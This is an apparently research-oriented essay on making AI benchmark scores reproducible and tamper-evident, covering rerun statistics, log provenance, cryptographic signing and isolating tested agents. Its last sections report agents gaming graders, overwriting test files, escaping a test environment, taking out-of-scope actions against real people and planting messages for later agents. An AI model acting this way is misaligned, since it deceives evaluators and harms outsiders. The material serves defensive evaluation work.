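Exact repetition is useful for finding faults, because any difference between runs must come from a change in the tool or the set-up. It reveals less about the tested system, because ten identical runs show no more than one run does about how often it succeeds. Running a model at temperature zero can also change the success rate being measured. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

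### How far apart may two runs be?

Suppose a test has 500 items. The tested system always gets 250 right, always gets 150 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. Its expected score is (250 + 50) / 500, or 60%.

Only the 100 uncertain items vary between runs. Each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the number of right answers has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5 items, which gives a rerun a standard error of 1.0 point. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 1.4 points, so two runs should differ by less than 1.96 × 1.4, or about 2.8 points, 95% of the time.

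An evaluator who knows only that the score was 60% will usually do another calculation, treating the items as a fresh random sample from a larger pool. This gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points, and a tolerance of about 6.1 points between two runs. Both calculations are correct, but they suit different claims.

| Claim | 95% margin with one run |
|---|---|
| A second run on the same 500 items will give a similar score | 2.8 points between the runs |
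| The system's long-run score on these 500 items is 60% | ±2.0 points |
| A run on 500 new items of the same kind will give a similar score | 6.1 points between the runs |
| The system gets 60% of all such questions right | ±4.3 points |

The tolerance for a rerun should be the smaller figure. An inspector who allowed 6.1 points would accept a gap of five points, which chance alone would produce about once in 2,500 pairs of runs. Such a gap probably means that the tool or the model has changed. A company that wants to claim its system is good at science questions in general needs the larger figure.

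It's impossible to tell from one run which items are uncertain, but two runs give a rough idea. In the example, about 50 items would change between right and wrong. Each change moves the score one item up or down, so the standard deviation of the difference is √50, or about 7 items, which is again 1.4 points. The first *WatchPoint* model had 113 changes in 980 tasks, which gives a tolerance of about 2.1 points for the whole set. Scores on small subsets vary much more. The second model's score on one project of about 20 tasks fell from 60% to 25%.

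Bjarnason and colleagues ran six combinations of model and agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, ten times at each of two temperatures. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the score was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The tolerance for two runs would therefore be between 2.8 and 5 points, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to chance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation from the same work that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36.

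More runs reduce only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. In the 500-item example, ten runs reduce the standard error for the fixed set from 1.0 point to 0.3. For the wider pool of questions, the standard error falls only from 2.2 points to 2.0, because the test still has only 500 questions. As with Im's repeated episodes, the ten runs do not amount to 5,000 separate items. Counting them that way would give a standard error of 0.7 points, which is wrong for both the fixed set and the wider pool. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) also warns against this mistake.

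*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, makes the same distinction. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all similar questions. It tests its methods on results from 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the usual formula gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

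The method that Keller and colleagues add is the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b

where p is the chance that a given system answers a given question correctly, a stands for the system's ability and b for how easy the question is. The model treats the values of b as random draws from one distribution and estimates everything together from all the systems' answers. When its assumptions fit the data, it gives similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins. It can't repair a benchmark whose questions are a poor sample of the wider pool, so a report that uses it should state what pool the questions are supposed to represent.

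The mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested AI models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid), but they answered each table question more consistently. Tests with the same average score can therefore need different tolerances, so the evaluator has to estimate the tolerance for each combination of test and system.

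### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Variation between runs can matter in itself. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to work around than one that fails a different 30% each day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) measured this variation for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It used GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench whose answer keys other researchers had checked. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

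Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The system in the 500-item example would score 0.8 over many runs. With only five runs, the measure tends to be somewhat too high, since a task with even odds of success would score 0.2 on average rather than 0. An agent that fails every task scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

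Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A combined reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks with one agent program for each, and they acknowledge that other programs could give different results.

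Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers from the same group, asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have reports include the variance for each task. NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also argues that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability. Its case is strong for agents that act without supervision. For a short multiple-choice test whose scores hardly vary between runs, five runs would mostly waste money, and a standard could instead require a small pilot to find out how many runs are worthwhile.

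### Can anyone reconstruct past results?

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined previously published results. In August 2026 they reported on one frozen version of Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made evaluations for the UK institute's tool. From its 129 candidates, they excluded one they had already audited and four that relied on at least one download that could change without notice, such as a data file with no fixed version. That left 124 evaluation units.

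For each unit, they searched the code, linked papers and documentation for the evidence behind a past claim. They applied a series of checks in a fixed order and recorded the first failure. The early checks covered whether the task and scorer came from an identifiable version, whether there was a definite claim to examine, whether the compared scores measured the same thing, and whether the systems' outputs were available. If a unit passed, they recalculated the result under each reasonable reading of the scoring rules.

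Only 14 of the 124 units had enough evidence, and the other 110 failed one of the checks. Qin and Tong handled seven of those 110 separately, as part of a random sample of ten. They could not tie the evidence to exact versions for 47 of the remaining 103. Another 35 had no stored outputs from different systems on the same items, and nine were missing the judge model's records. The last 12 had other problems, such as no rule for missing answers.

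Inspect's logs can store inputs, outputs, reference answers and scores, so the main problem was what people had kept and published. Running the evaluations again would not have solved this because, as Qin and Tong point out, a new run produces new evidence and can't show what happened in the earlier run.

Even when the evidence is available, the result of a comparison can depend on the scoring rule. Qin and Tong compared GPT-4o's published result on BBEH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with a reproduction in Inspect. The original was higher when averaged over all questions, at 22.3% against 21.5%. The reproduction was higher, at 7.9% against 6.0%, under the adjusted harmonic mean that the benchmark prescribes, which gives great weight to the tasks with the lowest scores. A tolerance for independent reproduction therefore has to specify the metric as well as the allowed difference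 in points.

The census covers one collection at one moment, and Qin and Tong don't offer its 11% success rate as an estimate for evaluations in general. They searched only public material, so they counted a log on a private server as missing. They also had to judge which claims to examine and which readings of the rules to accept. To check their software, they took five complete cases and deleted one kind of evidence at a time. The program stopped at the right point for all 20 deletions, which confirms that it applies their criteria but not that the criteria are right.

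The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. A compact summary may be enough to confirm that one system beat another, but confirming an exact score can require the stored output for every item.

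## How can a score be traced to its test and kept from alteration or loss?

Traceability depends on a chain of records, and each link settles a different question about a published score.

| Link | What the evaluator stores | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The figure, the metric and the run log's identifier | Which run the figure comes from |
| Aggregation code | The version of the code that combined the marks | Whether lost items counted as wrong |
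| Item scores | One mark for each item and attempt | Which items the system failed |
| Outputs | Every reply in full, including the judge model's | Whether the scorer marked the replies correctly |
| Settings | Prompt template, temperature, length and time limits | Whether a rerun repeats the same test |
| Model version and provider | Name, version, provider and request identifiers | Which system earned the score |
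| Item set | The exact items and reference answers, with their version | Whether the test has changed since |
| Tool commit | The exact version of the tool's source code | Whether a known bug affects the score |

A single missing record can prevent an auditor from checking a score. Suppose a report gives 60% on 500 items, and the evaluator kept everything except the item set and its version. A year later, after the maintainers have corrected some reference answers, an auditor rescores the stored replies with the current item set and gets 58%. Those corrections could account for the whole difference of ten right answers, or somebody could have altered ten marks before publication. The auditor can't tell which from the other seven records.

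Inspect can store most of this chain. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, part of the tool's documentation, a user can export the settings from a log and rerun the test with them. For several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the log also keeps the provider's identifier for each request, so an evaluator can ask the provider about a particular reply. By default, though, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A standard meant to preserve all of them has to require the option that stores them.

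### What published scores leave out

Few published scores come with anything close to a full chain of records linking them to their tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,843 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, evaluation tools and community contributions. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked them for the minimum information needed for a rerun. For an ordinary test, this was only the temperature and maximum reply length.

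At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the maximum length for 95.6%. For tests of agents, the list of required settings also included an evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no result had either. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' reports included none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside reports.

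Most scores also cannot be compared with another party's, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error.

Like Qin and Tong's census, the study doesn't cover logs on private servers, but a buyer with only the public sources can't see those logs either.

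Reuel and colleagues propose giving every score an address with up to five levels. For example, the address for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH would identify it as the model's accuracy on one part of MATH-500, as included in a composite index by the firm Artificial Analysis. This would prevent readers from comparing two "MATH" scores that are based on different questions.

### People, accidents and ordinary controls

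Suppose a team needs a score above 65% but has 60%, or 300 right answers out of 500. A staff member who can write to the log could change 26 marks from wrong to right. They could instead declare 50 of the failed items faulty and exclude them, which would raise the score to 300/450, or 66.7%.

Editing a score and excluding an item both have honest uses, such as correcting a judge model's mistake or removing an item whose sandbox crashed, and Inspect allows both. When somebody edits a score, Inspect keeps the earlier value and records the time, the author and optionally a reason, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*. The command for excluding items also records an author and a reason, but UK AISI's *inspect log* notes that it rewrites the log file in place. Rescoring adds the new scores next to the old ones unless the user chooses to overwrite the old ones, as UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*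 explains.

These change records help an honest team reconstruct what it did, but they don't stop a forger, who can type in a colleague's name or edit the file with another program. The documentation includes this warning: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." A standard therefore has to cover where the change records are kept as well as what is in them, because they are worth little if the person who edits a score can also edit them.

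The usual safeguard is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their task needs. For example, the account that runs tests could be allowed to add logs to the store but not change or delete existing ones. People who write tests could be allowed to change the test items but not the results, and whoever approves a result could have read-only access to everything. An inspector can test these limits by logging in under each role and trying a forbidden action.

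Separating the roles also prevents anyone from falsifying a result alone. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, compares this with payments, where one person approves and another pays, and gives an invented example of a failed approval. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's own chat window recorded a confirmation, but the firm's authorisation server had issued no permission naming that recipient and attachment, so the confirmation doesn't count under the firm's policy. Approval of a test result should likewise name the exact log the approver saw. Otherwise, somebody can change the log afterwards and leave the sign-off in place.

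A developer might replace hard test items with easy ones, or someone might load an outdated file by mistake. The tool can detect both if it computes a fingerprint of the item set before each run and compares it with one held by the test's owner. The developer must not be able to change the owner's fingerprint.

Evaluation tools use many software packages that their makers did not write, and one compromised package can put test records at risk. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) counted 11,508 packages behind 48 common open-source projects for building and running AI systems, though an evaluation tool needs only some of them. In early 2026, attackers published a release of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many model providers, with hidden code that stole cloud passwords and access keys. An attacker with such keys could read secret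 test items or rewrite logs. An evaluator can fix the exact version and hash of every package, so that a new release cannot enter unnoticed, and deny the accounts that run tests access to the stored results.

Scanning downloaded files offers limited protection. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners on synthetic model files, some of which contained harmful code. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 of 135 labelled groups of files. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. A rule that requires a scan should at least treat "no verdict" as a failure.

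Run logs can also be a security risk. An Inspect log names the code that scored it, and rescoring the log or resuming an interrupted run executes that code. An auditor who receives a log from an unknown source should therefore rescore it on an isolated machine.

Fingerprints and signatures can reveal that a log is missing, but recovering it takes a backup, stored out of reach of any single fault or person. A second disk that immediately copies every change is not enough, because it also copies deletions. A team doesn't know whether its backup works until it has restored a log on another machine, checked the log's fingerprint, rescored it and compared the result with the published score.

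Smaller accidents, such as crashes and conflicting edits, need separate controls. Inspect can recover finished items after a crash. On Amazon's S3 storage, it can also refuse to save a file that somebody else has changed since the user opened it. Without this check, two reviewers correcting the same log could overwrite each other's work.

A log should be kept for as long as its score is in use. If a regulator relies on a score for as long as a product is on sale, the log has to last at least that long, with some time added for disputes. Zhao includes a case where a firm lost an hour of records when it moved to new storage. The auditor couldn't determine whether the firm had followed its policy, and reported the lost log as a fault in itself. Storage is a real cost for tests of agents, whose logs can run to several gigabytes, although Inspect's newer format has cut typical logs to about a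 tenth of their previous size.

### From hashes to signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If an evaluator prints the item set's hash in a report, anyone who later obtains the file can check that it is the same one. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) applies hashing to whole reports on computer hardware, linking every number in the text, tables and figures to the measurement behind it.

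A hash chain protects a list of entries and their order. Each fingerprint covers both its own entry and the fingerprint before it. The following toy version is far too weak for real use, but a reader can check it by hand. Write each entry as the item's number followed by 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Take three items that the system got right, wrong and right, for a score of 2/3:

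- Item 1: 0 × 31 + 11 = 11, which leaves 11.
- Item 2: 11 × 31 + 20 = 361, which leaves 70.
- Item 3: 70 × 31 + 31 = 2,201, which leaves 67.

Suppose somebody now changes item 2 to "right", which raises the score to 3/3. The entry becomes 21, and repeating the calculation gives 11 × 31 + 21 = 362, which leaves a remainder of 71. The log still has 70, so the change is visible. If the forger replaces 70 with 71, item 3 no longer fits, because 71 × 31 + 31 = 2,232 leaves a remainder of 1 and the log has 67. If the forger also replaces 67 with 1, the chain runs 11, 71, 1 and passes every check.

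Only someone who wrote down the original final fingerprint, 67, can detect the complete rewrite. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) makes the same distinction for the logs of hacking agents. A chain alone reveals removed, altered or reordered entries, but detecting a full rewrite requires an anchor outside the system, such as a trusted timestamp or storage that can't be overwritten.

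A digital signature links a log to its signer, who signs with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If it is valid, the key's holder signed exactly this log and can't later disown it. But an evaluator with its own key can also sign a rewritten log. Some tools don't use signatures yet. Any party could edit the reports produced under *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for evaluating agents, although its designers plan to add signatures.

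An external timestamp makes later changes to a log detectable. The evaluator sends the log's final fingerprint, but not the log itself, to an independent service, which adds the date and signs both. The signed record shows that the log existed in this form by that date, and a version rewritten later would not match the fingerprint. The timestamp does not show that the log was accurate in the first place.

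### Linking a result to the software that produced it

Signed records can also cover the evaluation tool itself. An attestation is a signed statement, which others can check, of which software ran on which inputs. The in-toto system produces attestations for each step in building a program, and Sigstore lets open-source projects sign their releases for free. Together they let an evaluator check that a copy of the tool came from the expected source code and build process. They offer little protection if attackers control the build process, since it may then sign the attackers' version. They also work less well for the tested system. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that developers can't repeat a training run exactly, so a model file's hash shows that the file is unchanged but not that it came from the training its developer describes.

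Neither system links a score to the run that produced it. To close this gap, Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that authors should be unable to alter or deny what their computation produced. Under their proposal, an observer program must record the run without changing it or reading its data, an independent party must hold the signing key, and anyone must be able to check the signature.

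To use K-Veritas, the author types a short prefix before the usual command. The program records what the run prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures processor, memory and disk use every second. At the end it combines everything into one hash and sends only that to a server, which signs it.

Keita and Homan's signing service would stop somebody from inventing a score in a text editor or changing a log after the run. They acknowledge that it would not stop an author who controls the operating system and feeds the observer false measurements. Anyone who stole the server's key could also sign anything. Keita and Homan propose that conferences start with voluntary use and make it compulsory after three to eight years, with several independent signing services. Since they built the service they recommend, it would be sensible to require an outside test of its defences.

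**Hardware-attested execution** addresses the problem of a dishonest operating system. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an encrypted area whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run benchmarks for a model developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The protected area starts from a public software image and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs a hash of the image together with the key.
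2. The developer and the auditor each check that signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and items.
3. The software inside decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the items, and the software publishes it in a public log.

The developer never sees the test items, nor the auditor the model, but both have to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken such hardware protections before. Repeating the test on another maker's hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also create another place where the items or the model could leak.

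The prototype processed text for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it costs on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference arose because the prototype had to use a general-purpose processor, and the protection itself slightly more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with graphics processors that support the protection. The prototype also had to use a compressed copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The copy scored 51.4% on a knowledge test where the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, so a signed statement about the copy is weak evidence about the original.

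**Zero-knowledge proofs** rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. Such a proof lets others verify that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers in it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the model's internal numbers. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and produces the score, along with a proof that this model gets this score on these texts.

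Producing the proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and an input of 512 tokens, and checking it took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations, measured separately, not a complete evaluation. The design suits scores that follow directly from one pass through the model, such as how well it predicts a text. It is less suited to testing agents, which may write many thousands of tokens and use tools. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance methods for running models, rates proofs of this kind as still needing research and development for the largest models, and reports that none of four vendors offered them.

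| Method | What it shows | Whom one must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | This is the same file | Whoever supplied the original hash | Almost nothing |
| Hash chain | Nobody has changed part of the log | Whoever holds the final fingerprint | Almost nothing |
| Digital signature | The key's holder signed this log | The key's holder | Small, plus guarding the key |
| External timestamp | The log existed by this date | The timestamping service | Small |
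| Software attestation | The tool came from this build process | The people and machines that build it | Some set-up work |
| Observer with an outside key | The observer recorded this run and score | The computer's operating system and the signing service | Small, plus running the service |
| Hardware attestation | This code, model and item set gave this result | The hardware maker | About 48 times in the prototype, perhaps 5 later |
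| Zero-knowledge proof | This model gives this score on these texts | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Minutes for a short text and a small model |

Hashes, signatures and timestamps are easy enough to add that a standard could require them of every tool. Hardware attestation makes sense when the score matters a lot and neither side will show the other its secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs are too limited to require yet.

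### A perfectly signed log of a false result

All these methods would have protected the wrong scores described earlier just as well as correct ones. The harness that recorded script failures as successes could have signed every entry. A faulty processor may also produce wrong scores. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large data centres in which about one core in a thousand made arithmetic errors without any error message. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a project that hashed every request and response and sealed each completed run. The software worked as intended, but the measurements failed the reliability test that the researchers set in advance.

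A log can also be false from the moment the software writes it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a program that runs coding agents, and then made the program write false logs. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none whose log an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

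Checking a log against a second record detects alterations far better than reading the log carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 logs, panels of three people noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the untouched logs. The researchers also placed a separate program between the agent software and the model to copy every message and process, then compared its record with the log in both directions. This comparison, using rules fixed before the runs began, found 64 of 66 alterations. It also showed that SWE-agent, used as released, had left some of the model's actions out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs.

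The experiments used short coding tasks and agent software rather than complete evaluation tools, but the reasoning also applies to those tools because they usually write the only log of their own runs. A second record is also practical to keep, since it takes up about one to three times as much space as the logs it checks. The model provider may already have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched their own record exactly. An auditor could use the stored request identifiers to spot-check an Inspect log in the same way. A match is much weaker evidence when the provider is the company whose model is being tested.

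Zhao explains why it is harder to show that a record is complete than to show a violation. Suppose the claim is that a person approves every email an agent sends. If the record of permissions is complete, one authenticated email without a valid permission disproves the claim. To support the claim, an auditor needs a record that would have shown any email missing from the agent's log, and signing the log does not provide this.

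### The best of 20 runs

A company can mislead readers even when all its logs are genuine. For example, it could run the earlier 500-item test 20 times and publish only the best result. The system's expected score on that test was 60%, and each rerun's score had a standard error of 1.0 point due to chance.

The chance that one run scores below 60 + z points is Φ(z), the cumulative probability of the normal distribution, so the chance that all 20 do is Φ(z)^20. This equals one half when z is about 1.8. The best run therefore has an even chance of exceeding 61.8%, and it averages about 61.9%, so the company gains about 1.9 points on average without altering anything.

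A rerun would probably not expose this. A new run would score about 60% on average, which is 1.9 points below the inflated score and within the 2.8-point tolerance for two runs of this test. An inspector who reran the test once would accept the inflated score about four times in five. The gain grows with the standard error, so on a small test of agents with a standard error of 3 points, picking the best of 20 runs would add about 5.6 points.

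The remedy is to register runs in advance by depositing a plan with an outside party. The plan specifies the model version, the item set's hash, the settings, the number of runs, how to combine their scores and what would justify excluding an item. The evaluator must then report every registered run, including any that fail. Private practice runs of the same system don't bias the registered score, because chance affects each run independently and the expected score is still 60%.

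A company could still register 20 plans and mention only one, or call a run a technical failure when it starts badly. The register should therefore be public and show every plan for each model. K-Veritas helps count runs because its server records each one made under the observer when it ends, even if it fails or is interrupted, and the signed report includes the total. It can't count runs made without the observer. The test's owner can keep a more reliable count if the owner has to release the secret items for each run.

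Registration doesn't show that the reported number came from the registered run, so Keita and Homan treat it as a complement to signed results. Registration seems to be rare, since the field for a link to a registered plan was empty throughout Reuel and colleagues' data. Some plans may exist without a link, but readers of those results would have had no way to find them. In one example of registration, Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments, of which 45 held, and they list the ones that did not.

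### Open tests and secret tests

Openness makes errors easier to find. Users discovered several of the scoring bugs described earlier because they could read the code and compare results. But a full run log contains the test items and usually the reference answers, and developers may train later systems on them once the log is public.

A test's owner can usually make the general scoring code public while keeping the items secret for as long as the test is in use. The owner publishes a hash of the item set at the start and the items when the test is retired. Anyone can then confirm that these were the original items and look for wrong reference answers. If the owner also hashes each item separately, they can show a disputed item to a complainant without revealing the rest.

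If a reference answer is only A, B, C or D, anyone with its hash can hash all four letters and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random string to each answer before hashing it prevents this.

Until the test items are published, everyone else depends on the people who can see them. A regulator or independent auditor could inspect the items and rescore the full logs under a confidentiality agreement. This is cheaper than advanced cryptography and lets the reviewer notice bad questions. Hardware attestation is useful when the two sides can't agree on a reviewer. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, however, only a single combined result leaves the protected area, so if the scorer later turns out to be faulty, nobody has the replies to rescore. A standard that accepts this method should also require an encrypted copy of the full log, with the key held by a third party.

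## How can a tool be protected from the AI system it tests?

An AI agent under test can sometimes act on the computer that tests it. It has to run commands and edit files to do its tasks, which may also let it find the reference answers or change the program that marks its work. NIST notes that the ability to run code gives an agent many new ways to pass a task without solving it as the designers intended.

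An ordinary scoring bug misgrades some share of answers regardless of who wrote them, but an agent that keeps trying until something passes may end up with exactly the answers that the scorer gets wrong. Limited accounts and signed logs can restrain a dishonest employee, but the agent works inside the tool during the test, so a false pass can be in the log before anyone signs it. An agent can cause a false pass without a dishonest motive, and *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut "cheating", whether or not the model meant to deceive.

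### What agents get away with

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, reported an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. The team built an agent that exploited the testing software instead of doing the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% or very nearly on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, without solving a single task. The team blames poor isolation between the agent and the software that marks it, not only bugs in scoring code. Because the agent was built to cheat, its results show how high a false score can go but not how many published scores are false.

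A larger audit, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), tested whether three leading models could pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The researchers told the models to look for shortcuts but didn't show them the scoring code. The models succeeded at least once on 409 tasks (22%). A judge model classified which passes were shortcuts, and the researchers found no false alarms in the 49 cases they checked by hand.

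Loopholes on that scale can matter far more than ordinary scoring errors. If a system truly solves 60% of tasks and the scorer accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers, those errors add 0.8 percentage points to the score. If 22% of the unsolved tasks have a loophole and the system uses every one, the loopholes add 8.8 points.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, searched its old run logs for cases where agents cheated without being told to. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, divide these cases into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the task intended. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and in 4.8% on an internal version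 of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

An average over several models can understate the effect of cheating on one model's score. In only 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, CAISI found code that passed the tests without properly fixing the fault. All five cases came from one model, o4-mini, and raised its score on 498 tasks by one point. CAISI also found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

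AISI later looked for cheating attempts in its own hacking exercises, and every model it tested made some. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried, and thinks training methods matter a good deal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*.

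### Keeping the scorer and the answers out of reach

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published a checklist covering problems like these, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. When they applied it to ten benchmarks, they found flawed tasks in seven, flawed scoring in seven, and shortcomings in how all ten reported results.

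The checklist requires that agents be fully isolated from the reference results. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, failed this requirement because agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without resolving a task. SWE-bench Verified handles this better because it restores its test files before scoring. CAISI found five models editing those files, including o4-mini in eight tasks, but none of them gained anything by it. A standard could go further and require scoring to run on a separate machine that has its own copy of the tests and can't be reached from the agent's workspace. If the scorer has to monitor the task as it runs, as in CVE-Bench, it should still run where the agent has no access.

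The workspace must not contain answers either. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Before each run, the tool can search the workspace for the reference answers and block the run if it finds one. This search won't catch an answer in another form, such as a later version of the program with the fault fixed, so a person also needs to look through the workspace when the test is first set up.

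A tool should treat everything the agent submits as untrusted data. A submitted program may do more than the task asked, and a written answer may contain instructions aimed at the judge model. The HumanEval harness described earlier had a related weakness, since a program could make its output pass as equal to any expected result. A tool should run submitted code in isolation, accept only plain values such as numbers or text from it, and compare them with the reference answers in a separate process. A judge model should have no permission to change results, and its prompt should clearly mark where the submitted answer begins and ends.

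### The internet, realism and secret items

Cutting off the internet removes many ways to look up answers, but it can also make a test less realistic, because programmers and agents both install packages and read documentation. CAISI's compromise, described in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, is that its coding tests now run offline, while its hacking tests allow package installation and a list of approved sites. CAISI had previously run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading their logs. A test's specification should therefore state what internet access the agent gets.

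AISI used to give agents open internet access in hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* on what went wrong in July 2026 covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

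AISI had allowed the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. These measures seem a sensible minimum for any tool that tests agents online.

An evaluator also has to check that the isolation works. OpenAI describes hacking tests by the security company Irregular in which a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet, although the tests were meant to be offline. Before every run, a tool can try to connect to a forbidden address from inside the sandbox and stop if the connection succeeds.

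Every run needs a fresh environment, because leftovers can help the next agent. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, failed to clear correct answers from the processor's memory. Deleting the sandbox after each run removes leftovers from the test machine but not from the internet. In AISI's incident, an agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A tool that lets agents post to outside sites therefore can't guarantee that each run starts fresh.

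Tests that use live websites can also break when the sites change. Zhu and colleagues found that this had happened to 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, lowering a leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. Stored copies of the sites would keep the test stable but make it somewhat less realistic.

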